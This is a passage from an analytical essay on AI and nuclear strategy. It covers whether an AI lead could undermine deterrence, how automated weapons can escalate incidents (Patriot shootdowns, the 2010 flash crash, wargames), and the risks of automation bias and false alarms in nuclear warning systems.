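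In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) replies that much of the cost of weapons comes from mental work, which AI could do. Pimpale expects AI to be able to cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, citing the financial accounts of two American rocket companies. They spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, and another 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales.

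These figures make a twofold or threefold saving much more plausible than a tenfold one. If AI did all the research, administration and sales for free, the companies would still spend 31 to 51 per cent of what they do now. To reach a tenfold reduction, they would also have to cut the cost of producing the rockets by 70 to 80 per cent. That may be possible, since production also includes engineering work and some components cost far more than their materials. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000 but contain a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

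### Whether the leader could escape retaliation

Fearon's chapter is mostly about the third step. He argues that a state with AGI could neither destroy a well-protected nuclear arsenal in one blow (what strategists call a "splendid first strike") nor reliably stop the surviving weapons. He also considers superintelligence but refuses to assume that it could do anything the laws of physics allow, because no policy could protect against such an opponent.

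Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani reach similar conclusions in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Winter-Levy studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment, and Lalwani worked on technology policy at the White House.

Fearon's first reason is complexity. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. Suppose Arden has 100 hidden launchers and Belmar has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is only 37 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance of destroying them all, Belmar would need a 99.99 per cent chance against each. Even one survivor could make the attack a disaster, since, according to Winter-Levy, a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

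Belmar could not test its plan either. It could practise against models of Arden's forces, but those would be only as good as its intelligence about them, and a rehearsal against the real forces might look like the start of an attack. Arden's losses may also not be independent, since one undetected software error could save dozens of launchers at once. Fearon does not see how even AGI could reliably estimate the odds for an operation that nobody has tried.

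Fearon draws on Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that combining data from many sensors to find every weapon may be beyond any computer, and that the defender can always make the task harder by adding decoys. Winter-Levy would not go quite so far, but he and Lalwani note that some countermeasures are very cheap, such as putting netting over roads or playing recordings of a submarine underwater.

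Geist also expects AI to improve deception. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, he thinks it may act as a "fog of war machine" that helps deterrence survive. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same phrase but list such a machine among possible superweapons. Geist's interpretation seems better for this problem, because deception mostly helps whoever is hiding, and here that is the state preparing to retaliate.

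The defender can also move its weapons. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States could put its missile submarines in Lake Superior, Russia in Lake Baikal and China in Lake Qinghai, where enemy ships and submarines could not follow. Fearon credits this idea to Andrew Lim.

Finally, a nuclear weapon can be delivered without a ballistic missile. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a missile defence that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence could miss a weapon brought in by sea or smuggled in by truck. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross oceans by itself.

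Together these are strong reasons to doubt that a state could disarm a major nuclear power. But many of them are measures the defender could take, and some, such as putting missile submarines in Lake Baikal, have not been taken yet. The defender needs time, money and some idea of the threat it will face. Some of the measures are also dangerous in themselves, above all hiding nuclear bombs in a rival's cities.

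Pimpale thinks the leader could win this contest by outspending the defender. Radar satellites might spot the wakes of moving submarines, and laser-equipped ones might find submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines, while tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would target any missiles that survived the attack.

In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, which favours the side with the missiles. AI then cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000. That is a hundredfold fall, but Pimpale forecasts a tenfold one, which would only make the two prices equal. Cheap decoys would then give the advantage back to the side with the missiles.

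### Weakening retaliation without eliminating it

The leader might not need to stop every warhead. Winter-Levy says nuclear strategists have long disagreed about this. Most academics think that if a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the destruction would make "winning" meaningless. American policymakers have long assumed that losing two cities is meaningfully different from losing twenty, and that the ability to limit the damage is worth having. How much damage a country would accept is a political question, and the answer may depend on what is at stake.

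In the bargaining example with Arden and Belmar, a state with an AI monopoly did better by attacking once it could halve the harm from retaliation. Pimpale adds that very accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths in the country under attack from millions to tens of thousands. This might weaken the moral reluctance to strike.

Fearon accepts that AI could somewhat improve the odds that a first strike succeeds. But he doubts that a leader would plan one on that basis, because the gains would rarely seem worth the risk. He is more worried about a severe crisis, in which each side already fears that the other will fire first.

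He is probably right about peacetime. But a partial advantage could help the leading state even if that state never attacks. If a crisis between nuclear powers is a contest over who will accept more risk, a state that expects to lose two cities can hold out longer than one that expects to lose twenty.

### Dominance without a first strike

A country leading in AI might also rely on wealth and cyberattacks rather than target its rival's nuclear weapons. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that it could use an early lead to interfere with its rival's AI development, then build an economic and eventually a military advantage.

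This strategy has not worked reliably in the past. North Korea has held out against far richer enemies, and Winter-Levy calls the record of sanctions, information operations and cyberattacks against nuclear-armed states "extremely mixed, to put it very generously".

Still, North Korea may be a poor guide to what a superpower could lose. It has few allies and little trade, and nobody has been able to disable all its infrastructure at once. A larger country could lose its export markets, then its allies, then its influence over disputed waters, without ever reaching a point where it could credibly threaten nuclear war. Fearon himself acknowledges that AI could help a state take territory that its nuclear-armed opponent does not regard as vital.

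An AI lead could be worth a great deal, perhaps including control of Taiwan, without amounting to a decisive strategic advantage. It would give a rival good reason to race, but much less reason to start a war that might destroy it. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not "rule the world", and that if AGI undermines deterrence, everyone is in danger whoever wins. This slightly oversimplifies the possibilities because it leaves out a lead that is valuable but not decisive.

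### Whether there would be enough time

For Winter-Levy, the fourth step comes down to whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than rivals adapt. If it does, rivals will be vulnerable for a time. Something like this happened between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the US Navy was sometimes good at tracking Soviet submarines and the Soviet Union was slow to respond, though the United States never came close to being able to disarm it.

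Hendrycks and colleagues think the first mover could stay ahead for years, or indefinitely. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Fearon, expect the major powers to reach each milestone at nearly the same time. Delaney notes that the trailing country might steal the leader's models even after AI research had started to accelerate, though it might not have enough chips to use them fully.

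Much also depends on what the rival can see. It would notice tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit years before they were ready, but it would have almost no way to detect software that found launchers in satellite pictures the leader already had. A sudden improvement in tracking, combined with missiles already in service, is therefore the version of this danger that leaves the least time to respond. Most of Fearon's objections would still apply, because the defender would have its existing submarines and mobile launchers, and the attacker could not test the plan.

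A decisive advantage over a major nuclear power looks unlikely but not impossible. The third of the four steps is the weakest. The first has become more plausible during 2026 but has not yet happened.

### What leaders believe

Karl Mueller, whose chapter follows Fearon's, argues that the risk of war depends less on the truth about AGI than on what leaders believe about it. Leaders have to decide whether to attack based on an estimate, before anyone can find out whether it is right. In 2003, the United States invaded Iraq largely because its leaders believed that Iraq had stocks of chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found none after the invasion.

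The errors do not have to be large to change a state's decision. In the bargaining example, sabotage became better than waiting once Arden saw more than a 25 per cent chance that Belmar would gain a decisive lead and use it against Arden. Suppose Arden is sure that Belmar would use such a lead. If Arden gives each of the four steps a 60 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is 13 per cent, and it waits. At 75 per cent for each step, the chance of all four is 32 per cent, and Arden chooses sabotage.

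The leader can also overestimate its advantage. If Belmar wrongly believed it could destroy all of Arden's missiles, it might start a war it would otherwise have avoided, even though Fearon's arguments were correct.

Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do. He admits that the US government has relatively little influence over how AGI is described, because AI companies have strong reasons to make big claims to investors.

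Official proposals and spending give some indirect evidence of what governments believe now. In the United States, a commission that advises Congress on China has called for a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as a bid for strategic monopoly. But the commission does not make policy. Patell and Guest report that in July 2025 the Pentagon made awards to four leading AI companies with a ceiling of $200 million. The original Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of American GDP, which today would be more than $100 billion. A government convinced that the winner would dominate the world would probably spend more, though it may see less need to when private companies are spending so much.

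Delaney reports that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. He still thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. This is an outsider's forecast of what Chinese leaders would think, not evidence that they already think it. Chinese military researchers tend to treat Google DeepMind's abilities as American state power, which shows suspicion but not a belief that a lead would be decisive.

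The evidence is consistent with two governments that want to lead in AI but do not yet expect the loser to be disarmed. A visible breakthrough could quickly change that expectation.

### Signs to watch for

These would raise the estimate that a lead could become decisive:

- AI systems match a human research method they have never seen, in a test like Epoch AI's, and independent checks confirm what they report.
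- AI takes over the parts of research that people still do. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty research tasks and rated how far AI automates each one, from 0 to 5, so later ratings could show this.
- The leading developer pulls further ahead with each generation of models, and rivals cannot close the gap by copying or theft.
- The price of an interceptor falls below the price of the missile and decoys it has to stop.
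- A state launches large numbers of radar satellites, or its rivals suddenly change how they hide submarines and launchers.

These would lower it:

- AI systems keep getting better at engineering, but people still have to supply the ideas and check the results.
- Rivals match each new model within a few months.
- Cheap decoys keep fooling the best AI tracking systems in military exercises.
- Nuclear powers add launchers, submarines or other means of delivery faster than anyone learns to find or stop them.

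Some of the same signs would show what governments believe. If a state rushes to disperse its launchers or starts a crash AI programme, its leaders are probably worried about a rival's lead, whether or not the worry is justified.

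## Tracing how automated forces turn an incident into a war

The battle in the strait had nothing to do with superintelligence. It began with a steering fault, and six minutes later Belmar's jets were in the air. Automated forces can turn an incident into a war in three ways:

- A machine breaks down or misidentifies something, and fires.
- Two automated systems react to each other, although each works as its designers intended.
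- Commanders approve what software recommends, because they have no time to check it or see no need to.

The strait example involved both a breakdown and machines reacting to each other. Most real cases involve only one of these, which makes it easier to see what would have stopped them.

### A machine makes a mistake

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who had studied the system on and off for more than 35 years, explains how this happened.

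A Patriot battery fires only if an operator approves in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down missiles in a nuclear war, when commanders would accept a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. After crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to trust it and then cut the crews' training and experience.

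In the first incident, the software classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, so the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, and Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* suggests that the crew might have avoided the mistake if systems like this had been working.

As a precaution, commanders then left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made the launchers ready. When radar interference produced a false missile track, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare, but because the battery was in automatic mode, this amounted to an order to fire. The interceptor flew towards the false track, and its seeker found the F-18 instead.

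The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, compared these errors with the Patriot's overall record. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles did any damage. But friendly aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same month, past as many as 60 batteries, which gave the batteries millions of opportunities to misidentify one. If there were two million, an error rate of one in a million would explain both losses, so even a very reliable weapon can shoot down friendly aircraft if it encounters enough of them.

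More human control would have helped, but it can make a defence too slow. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force forbade Patriot crews to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive before crews could get permission, so the order in effect made Patriot unusable. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles at the defended areas.

Neither shootdown risked a war, because the victims were allies. An accident can lead to war when it hits a rival who thinks it was deliberate and answers with force. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and took two days to admit it. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody, and Pakistan did not retaliate. If it had killed people during a crisis, Pakistan would have had much more reason to think the launch was deliberate.

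Accidents are harder to interpret when they involve uncrewed vessels. Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander at the think tank CNAS, told Breaking Defense (2024) that the rules for encounters at sea and in the air do not fit such vessels. Some rules require a lookout, which an uncrewed boat cannot have, and others cover only crewed craft. Belmar would therefore have had no agreed standard for telling a deliberate ramming from a steering fault.

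### Two systems react to each other

Automated systems can also cause a disaster when none of them malfunctions. The best-documented example is the "flash crash" of the American stock market on 6 May 2010. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied it in *The Flash Crash*, using records of every trade in the market where it began.

That afternoon, a mutual fund company used a computer program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers trade in fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and sold them on, often to each other. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official finding that in 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200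 more than they sold. Their trading raised the volume, which made the program sell faster.

Thirteen minutes after the selling began, the exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and within another 23 minutes they had nearly returned to their starting level. In the meantime, people had traded some shares at prices at least 60 per cent higher or lower than a few minutes earlier.

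Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders behaved no differently during the crash than on the three days before it. Testing each program separately would probably not have revealed the problem. The same applies to Belmar's drones and Arden's battery. Each navy might have tested its own system for years without ever testing it against the other's.

But a market can be stopped and corrected in ways that a battle cannot. An exchange stands between all the traders and can stop them all at once. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes a rule, introduced by regulators after the crash, that halts trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves 10 per cent within five minutes. Nobody could impose such a halt on both Arden and Belmar. The exchanges also cancelled the most extreme trades, but nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. Low prices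 attract buyers, who push prices up again, whereas heavy fire attracts nobody who would reduce it.

Those differences make war more dangerous than the market. But most weapons take time to reach their targets, while a sell order arrives almost instantly, which makes war less dangerous in that respect.

### Growth and speed

In a simple model, such an exchange of fire grows if each side answers with more force than it has just received, and dies out if each answers with less. Suppose each reply takes 30 seconds and uses 1.5 times the force just received. After ten replies, or five minutes, the force has grown about 58-fold (1.5^10 ≈ 57.7). If each reply instead uses 0.8 times the force received, the tenth is about a tenth the size of the first shot.

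| Each reply, as a multiple of the force received | Tenth reply, if the first shot is 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 58 |

The time between replies makes no difference to these figures, since the response rule determines whether the fighting grows. But the speed of the replies determines whether anyone can stop it. If each reply took twelve hours, the force would still grow 58-fold, but this would take five days, and the two presidents could telephone each other long before the end. In the strait, Arden's defence minister heard about the battle after 15 minutes.

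One side can end the spiral alone, even if the other answers every attack with greater force. If Belmar answers with 1.5 times the force it receives and Arden with 0.6 times, each pair of replies cuts the force by a tenth (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9), and the fighting fades. But Arden must be willing to absorb more force than it returns, which is hard for a navy under fire.

An incident can also escalate when both governments want to calm things down. Suppose each tells its forces to answer with only 0.9 times the force they receive, but each side's sensors overestimate the incoming force by a third. Each side then answers with 1.2 times what it actually received, and the force grows sixfold in ten replies while both governments believe they are showing restraint. Somebody would probably notice if this took five days, but probably not if it took five minutes.

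Limiting the number of automatic replies helps contain escalation. If each side's software may reply only once before an officer has to approve the next shot, automatic fire stops at 2.25 times the first shot, even when each reply is 1.5 times the size of the shot before it.

The model leaves out a good deal, including the fact that forces run out of weapons. It also treats force as a single quantity, although the first dead sailor may matter more to a government than ten lost drones.

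### Commanders act on a machine's advice

A commander can approve every strike and still control very little. Software combines reports from many sensors, identifies a target and recommends a strike. The target may move within minutes, so the staff cannot check much, and the commander approves because the software has been right many times before. The rival correctly sees an attack that an officer ordered, which may be harder to explain away than a stray drone.

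Something similar may have happened in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, when the US military reportedly prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an AI chatbot misidentified materials on board. CNN broke the story in September. *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026) quotes CNN's source as saying that the incident "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, complains that the technology industry missed a real danger because it was too busy with imaginary doomsdays.

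The claim that the incident "almost started a war" is one source's judgement, and China might well have responded to an interception with a protest. It matters more that a chatbot's error got as far as military preparations with people involved throughout. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, uses the case to argue that a "human in the loop" is less of a safeguard than it sounds. Intercepting a ship usually takes hours or days, which leaves time to find a mistake, but there is no such time when the target is a missile launcher that will drive away in ten minutes.

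People are also bad at supervising machines that are nearly always right. After the Patriot shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". American policy already required "positive human control" of such weapons, but Hawley found that in practice this could mean little more than having somebody at the console. Hawley considers an automated system with a poorly trained crew to be, in effect, fully automated.

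Training and doctrine can partly change how much crews defer to machines. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis air-defence systems and concludes that organisations can use similar technology in very different ways. It adds that even successful efforts to stop this deference do not prevent every accident, especially under stress.

Faster software could also give commanders more time. Horowitz notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that detecting a launch sooner would leave them longer to think about the response, although the general speed of AI-enabled war pushes people towards snap judgements. The effect depends largely on whether an armed force uses the minutes it saves to check the warning or to fire sooner.

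For now, AI in war is probably most often used to advise people. By 2025, both armies in Ukraine had fitted some drones with software that steers them over the last stretch to a target after jamming cuts the radio link, but people still chose most of the targets. Weapons that fire without human approval are used mainly in air and missile defence, where they have existed for decades. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much more autonomy armed forces have given their weapons, because they seldom publish the settings.

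### What wargames show

Nobody has observed flash escalation between two armed forces, so the most direct evidence comes from wargames. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published by RAND in 2020, describes a wargame set in a future where China dominates its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it. All sides have autonomous weapons.

The speed of those weapons led to escalation that the players had not intended. Some of it came from players changing how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve. This is risky because it makes a threat more credible by giving up some control over whether to carry it out. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

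Yuna Wong, who led the study, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the designers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. Instead the fighting spread until it killed people, and after that, she says, "it was a different game". Because this was a single game with no comparison group, it shows only that flash escalation is conceivable, not how likely it is or whether the same players would have escalated with crewed ships.

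*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) used a comparison group. It put 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams had lost a Predator drone, while the other three had lost a crewed aircraft and the four people aboard.

All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, and none of the four that lost a drone did. The drone teams joked about the loss, and one agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." The sample is small, but luck doesn't explain the result very well. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend a strike anyway, the chance that they would be the three that lost a crew is one in 35.

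A survey of 158 American officers also found that they favoured a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued. Russia did not visibly retaliate when Turkey shot down one of its drones in October 2015, but after Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. After Iran destroyed a $130 million American drone in 2019, Donald Trump stressed that nobody had been in it, and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

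So uncrewed forces may well make crises calmer, but only up to a point. Lin-Greenberg found in another game that a muted response to drone losses can encourage a rival to shoot down more drones, and expects states to lose patience if the losses mount.

A more serious problem for automated forces is that the restraint came from people who had half an hour to decide that losing a drone did not justify a war. Arden's battery fired immediately after the loss of an uncrewed boat and hit a crewed ship. The calming effect disappears if automated systems respond to the loss of a machine by killing people.

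CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a third set of games, from 2023, and is the most sceptical about "flash wars". It argues that the case for them rests on literature reviews, invented scenarios and games that were not designed to test anything. In its own two games, 29 people, each with at least ten years' national security experience, were randomly split into two groups. Both groups led a nuclear-armed state through three rounds of a crisis with a rival whose scripted moves became steadily more violent. Only one group knew how far the rival relied on AI.

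Knowing about the rival's AI made no statistically significant difference to how the players handled the early crisis or how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation. Most combined diplomacy with other kinds of pressure. But in the last round, after the rival had launched widespread conventional attacks, the players who did not know about its AI chose a stronger military response, though still a non-nuclear one, and argued that it would deter further attacks.

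Reassuringly, merely knowing that a rival uses AI did not make experienced people reckless. But with only 29 players, the games could easily have missed a moderate effect. They also had no comparison group whose rival lacked AI, and none of the players faced a machine that acted faster than they could. The result does not really conflict with RAND's, because RAND's game dealt with speed and these games tested uncertainty about a rival's AI.

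CSIS also argues that software trained on past crises would rarely predict a war, because most crises do not lead to one. That may be true if the training record is representative. Patriot had the opposite bias, because its designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks but the Army used it among many friendly aircraft.

### Why most fighting is slower

The hypothetical 30-second reply is realistic only at short range. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 7.5 kilometres in that time. If the two sides were 300 kilometres apart, each missile would take 20 minutes to arrive, and ten replies would take more than three hours. Ships are slower still. A side can reply faster only if it fires as soon as it detects a launch, without waiting to see what the missile hits.

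States also rarely let machines retaliate, since leaders like to keep their options open, as Horowitz argues. But they do delegate self-defence, which can be hard to distinguish from retaliation. Shooting down an incoming missile usually kills nobody, but a navy could also call it self-defence to fire at whoever launched the missile, which may kill a whole crew.

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 mostly supports the sceptics. Gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir in April, and India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India launched missile and air strikes on 7 May. Both countries then sent large numbers of drones across the border, and by 10 May they were hitting each other's air bases. That day, senior officers spoke by telephone and the two sides agreed to stop.

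In the model's terms, the multiple was clearly above one, but each round took hours or days, so people were able to end the fighting after four days. Using drones did not keep the conflict small. A government may tolerate losing its own drones, but it is less likely to tolerate an attack by someone else's. The conflict also does not show that more automated forces would have stopped as easily, because leaders on both sides were still deciding on the main attacks.

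Flash escalation remains a serious risk in a few settings. The clearest is short-range defence, especially in narrow or disputed waters, where ships, drones and coastal batteries operate within a few kilometres of each other and have seconds to react.

Cyber operations could also escalate automatically, because attacks arrive almost instantly. Software permitted to retaliate could exchange many attacks with a rival's software before anyone noticed, though software that only blocks attacks cannot start a spiral. The danger is limited because a damaging cyberattack usually depends on a weakness the attacker has found in advance, so the replies cannot keep growing for long, and because much of the damage is repairable. Attacks on military networks are more worrying. Some players in the CSIS games feared that cutting a rival's communications would leave its software giving advice based on old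 information.

A clash that began in one of these settings could grow more slowly once governments responded to the first deaths, but the first few minutes would still have left them with a much harder crisis to manage. Nuclear warning systems raise the same problem with far less room for error.

### Questions to ask about an automated system

1. What may it do without approval? Warning a crew, blocking an attack and shooting down a missile are all less dangerous than firing at the people who launched it.
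2. What happens if the crew does nothing? In automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires.
3. What did its designers expect it to meet, and what will it actually meet? If there are thousands of friendly or civilian craft for every enemy, even a tiny error rate matters.
4. How large is its reply compared with the attack, and how accurately can it measure the attack?
5. How many times may it reply before somebody has to approve the next shot?
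6. How long does it take to reply, and how long before someone with the authority to stop it hears about the fighting?
7. Does everyone who gives it orders know which mode it is in? The officer who asked for the launchers did not know, or had forgotten.
8. Can the loss of an uncrewed machine cause it to fire on people?
9. Has anyone tested it against a simulation of the rival's automated systems, as well as by itself?
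10. If it makes a mistake, who will tell the other side, and can they do so before the other side replies?

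## Assessing AI in nuclear warning and launch decisions

Arden's coastal battery fired on a ship before any officer had looked at the evidence. No government admits to letting a machine do that with nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use them. But such a promise covers only the last step of a long process, and armed forces have much more reason to use AI in the earlier steps.

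### From sensor to order

In the United States, warning of a missile attack would begin with satellites that detect the heat of rocket exhaust soon after launch. Ground radars would pick up the missiles minutes later. Software already helps tell a missile from a fire or a patch of sunlight, and AI could learn to do this better.

Command centres then combine the sensor reports with intelligence about what the enemy is doing, and officers judge how confident they are that the attack is real. The Pentagon wants AI to help with this work. Fujimoto and Benz describe its 2022 plan for a joint command system with three parts, "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI would mainly be used in the second part, to sort and analyse incoming data with increasing autonomy. One of the plan's five priorities is to bring nuclear command and control, the whole chain from sensor to launch crew, into this system.

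If the officers believe the alarm, they brief the president, and advisers present options that planners prepared in advance. A missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States, and one from a nearby submarine takes much less, so the president might have only a few minutes to choose. AI could estimate what the enemy intends, rank the options or draft new ones.

Finally, the president gives the order and crews launch the weapons. There is little reason to automate this step unless a state fears that an attack will kill whoever gives the orders. The Soviet Union feared this and built a "dead hand" system to retaliate if its leaders were dead. Rendall and colleagues treat the system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, which they think might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Most accounts say that a few officers in a bunker still had to make the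 final decision, so the system is a better precedent for launching without leaders than for removing humans from the decision. It also gave Soviet leaders a reason to wait out a doubtful alarm, since somebody could retaliate even if they died.

Perry World House (2026) notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing one.

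### What the last person sees

Suppose that only the president can approve a launch. An officer reports with high confidence that 120 missiles are coming and the first will land in 14 minutes, then reads out three options. If software counted the missiles, set the confidence level and chose the options, the president can refuse but has little basis for deciding whether to. The officer cannot help much either if the command centre's screen shows only the software's conclusion.

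Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, likewise warns that commanders may get a menu of options that leaves out the more creative ones, and that leaders under stress may defer to a machine, as air-defence crews sometimes do. Psychologists call this deference automation bias. Kimball also calls the "human in the loop" principle necessary but insufficient, because states have no agreed rules for it and no way of holding each other to account.

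Training may reduce automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) showed pictures of aircraft to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and 702 civilians of similar age and education. Each person had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly, then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about 8 per cent of the time and the civilians about 18 per cent, after adjustment for other differences between the groups.

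That is encouraging, but these figures come from the easier pictures, in which people could check the wings and tail for themselves. A president who hears "120 missiles" can't check the report that way. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer if they had heard that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested. Giving weight to testing is sensible with aircraft, but nobody can test a nuclear warning system on a real attack, so "extensive testing" would mean simulations and the occasional missile test.

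People can also be wrong to overrule a machine. Kahn and colleagues recount that the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 even though the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. The crew, under extreme stress, believed otherwise.

### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning computers. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him on board. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and within minutes they decided that the alarm was false.

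On 3 June 1980, the screens showed a few missiles, then hundreds. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts, and again the sensors had detected nothing. A faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar was replacing 0s with 2s in routine messages that should have reported no missiles.

The third alarm was Soviet, and harder to dismiss. On 26 September 1983, a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Relations were very bad, and Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month, killing 269 people. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, could not wait for radar confirmation, because missiles that far away would still have been below the radars' horizon. He reported a false alarm, partly because he distrusted the new system and partly because he thought a real American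 attack would begin with hundreds of missiles. He later said he had not been sure. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust.

Petrov had no power to launch anything, and his superiors might have reached the same conclusion without him. But he contributed an idea of how a nuclear war would start, which the satellites could not provide. In the two American cases, officers needed less insight because they could bypass the faulty computers and ask the people at the sensors.

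This history is biased because nobody has ever launched a large nuclear missile attack. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would have been right every time so far.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose there is a 1 in 10 million chance on any given day that Belmar will attack Arden with nuclear missiles. Arden's warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks, but it also gives a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 peaceful days. One morning the alarm sounds. How likely is the attack to be real?

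Over a billion such days, Belmar would attack on 100, and the system would catch 99 of those attacks. It would also sound the alarm on about 10,000 peaceful days. So only 99 of about 10,100 alarms would be real, or just under 1 per cent. The same calculation in symbols is:

(0.99 × 0.0000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.0000001 + 0.00001) ≈ 0.0098

The system's "99 per cent accuracy" is the chance that it raises an alarm if there is an attack. Arden needs to know the chance that an alarm is real, which is much lower because attacks are so much rarer than errors. An officer who has heard only the accuracy figure may think that the alarm is 99 per cent likely to be real.

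The assumed error rate is optimistic. One false alarm in 100,000 days is about one every 274 years, but the United States had the two serious false alarms described above within seven months.

Suppose Arden's officers wrongly believe that the system errs on only 1 day in 100 million. After an alarm, they would put the chance of a real attack at 91 per cent. If they recommend retaliation whenever they think an attack is more likely than not, they will recommend it at every alarm, and about 99 in 100 of those recommendations will be wrong.

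A more accurate system can therefore increase the danger. Suppose the officers now recognize 99 of every 100 false alarms, so that a mistaken launch occurs once every 10 million days. Arden then installs an AI system that produces a tenth as many false alarms, but the officers trust it so much that they recognize only 80 of every 100. A mistaken launch now occurs once every 5 million days, which doubles the risk. In this example, the new system makes Arden safer only if the officers still recognize more than 90 of every 100 false alarms.

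The answer also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm:

| Chance of an attack that day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% |

Officers should take the same alarm from the same machine much more seriously in a severe crisis, because an attack is more likely then. But no sensor measures how likely an attack was before the alarm. Someone has to judge that from the politics, and a leader who wrongly thinks the enemy is about to strike will see confirmation in an alarm that means very little.

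The same calculation applies to Petrov's reasoning. Suppose an attack was likely enough that an alarm would normally have a 50 per cent chance of being real. If only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with five missiles, but half of all false alarms would show five, the chance that his alarm was real falls to 2 per cent.

Confirmation from a second sensor is even more useful. Suppose Arden also has a radar that catches 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly reports an attack 1 time in 1,000. On an ordinary day, if the radar confirms the alarm, the chance of a real attack rises from 1 per cent to 91 per cent. If the radar shows nothing, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000.

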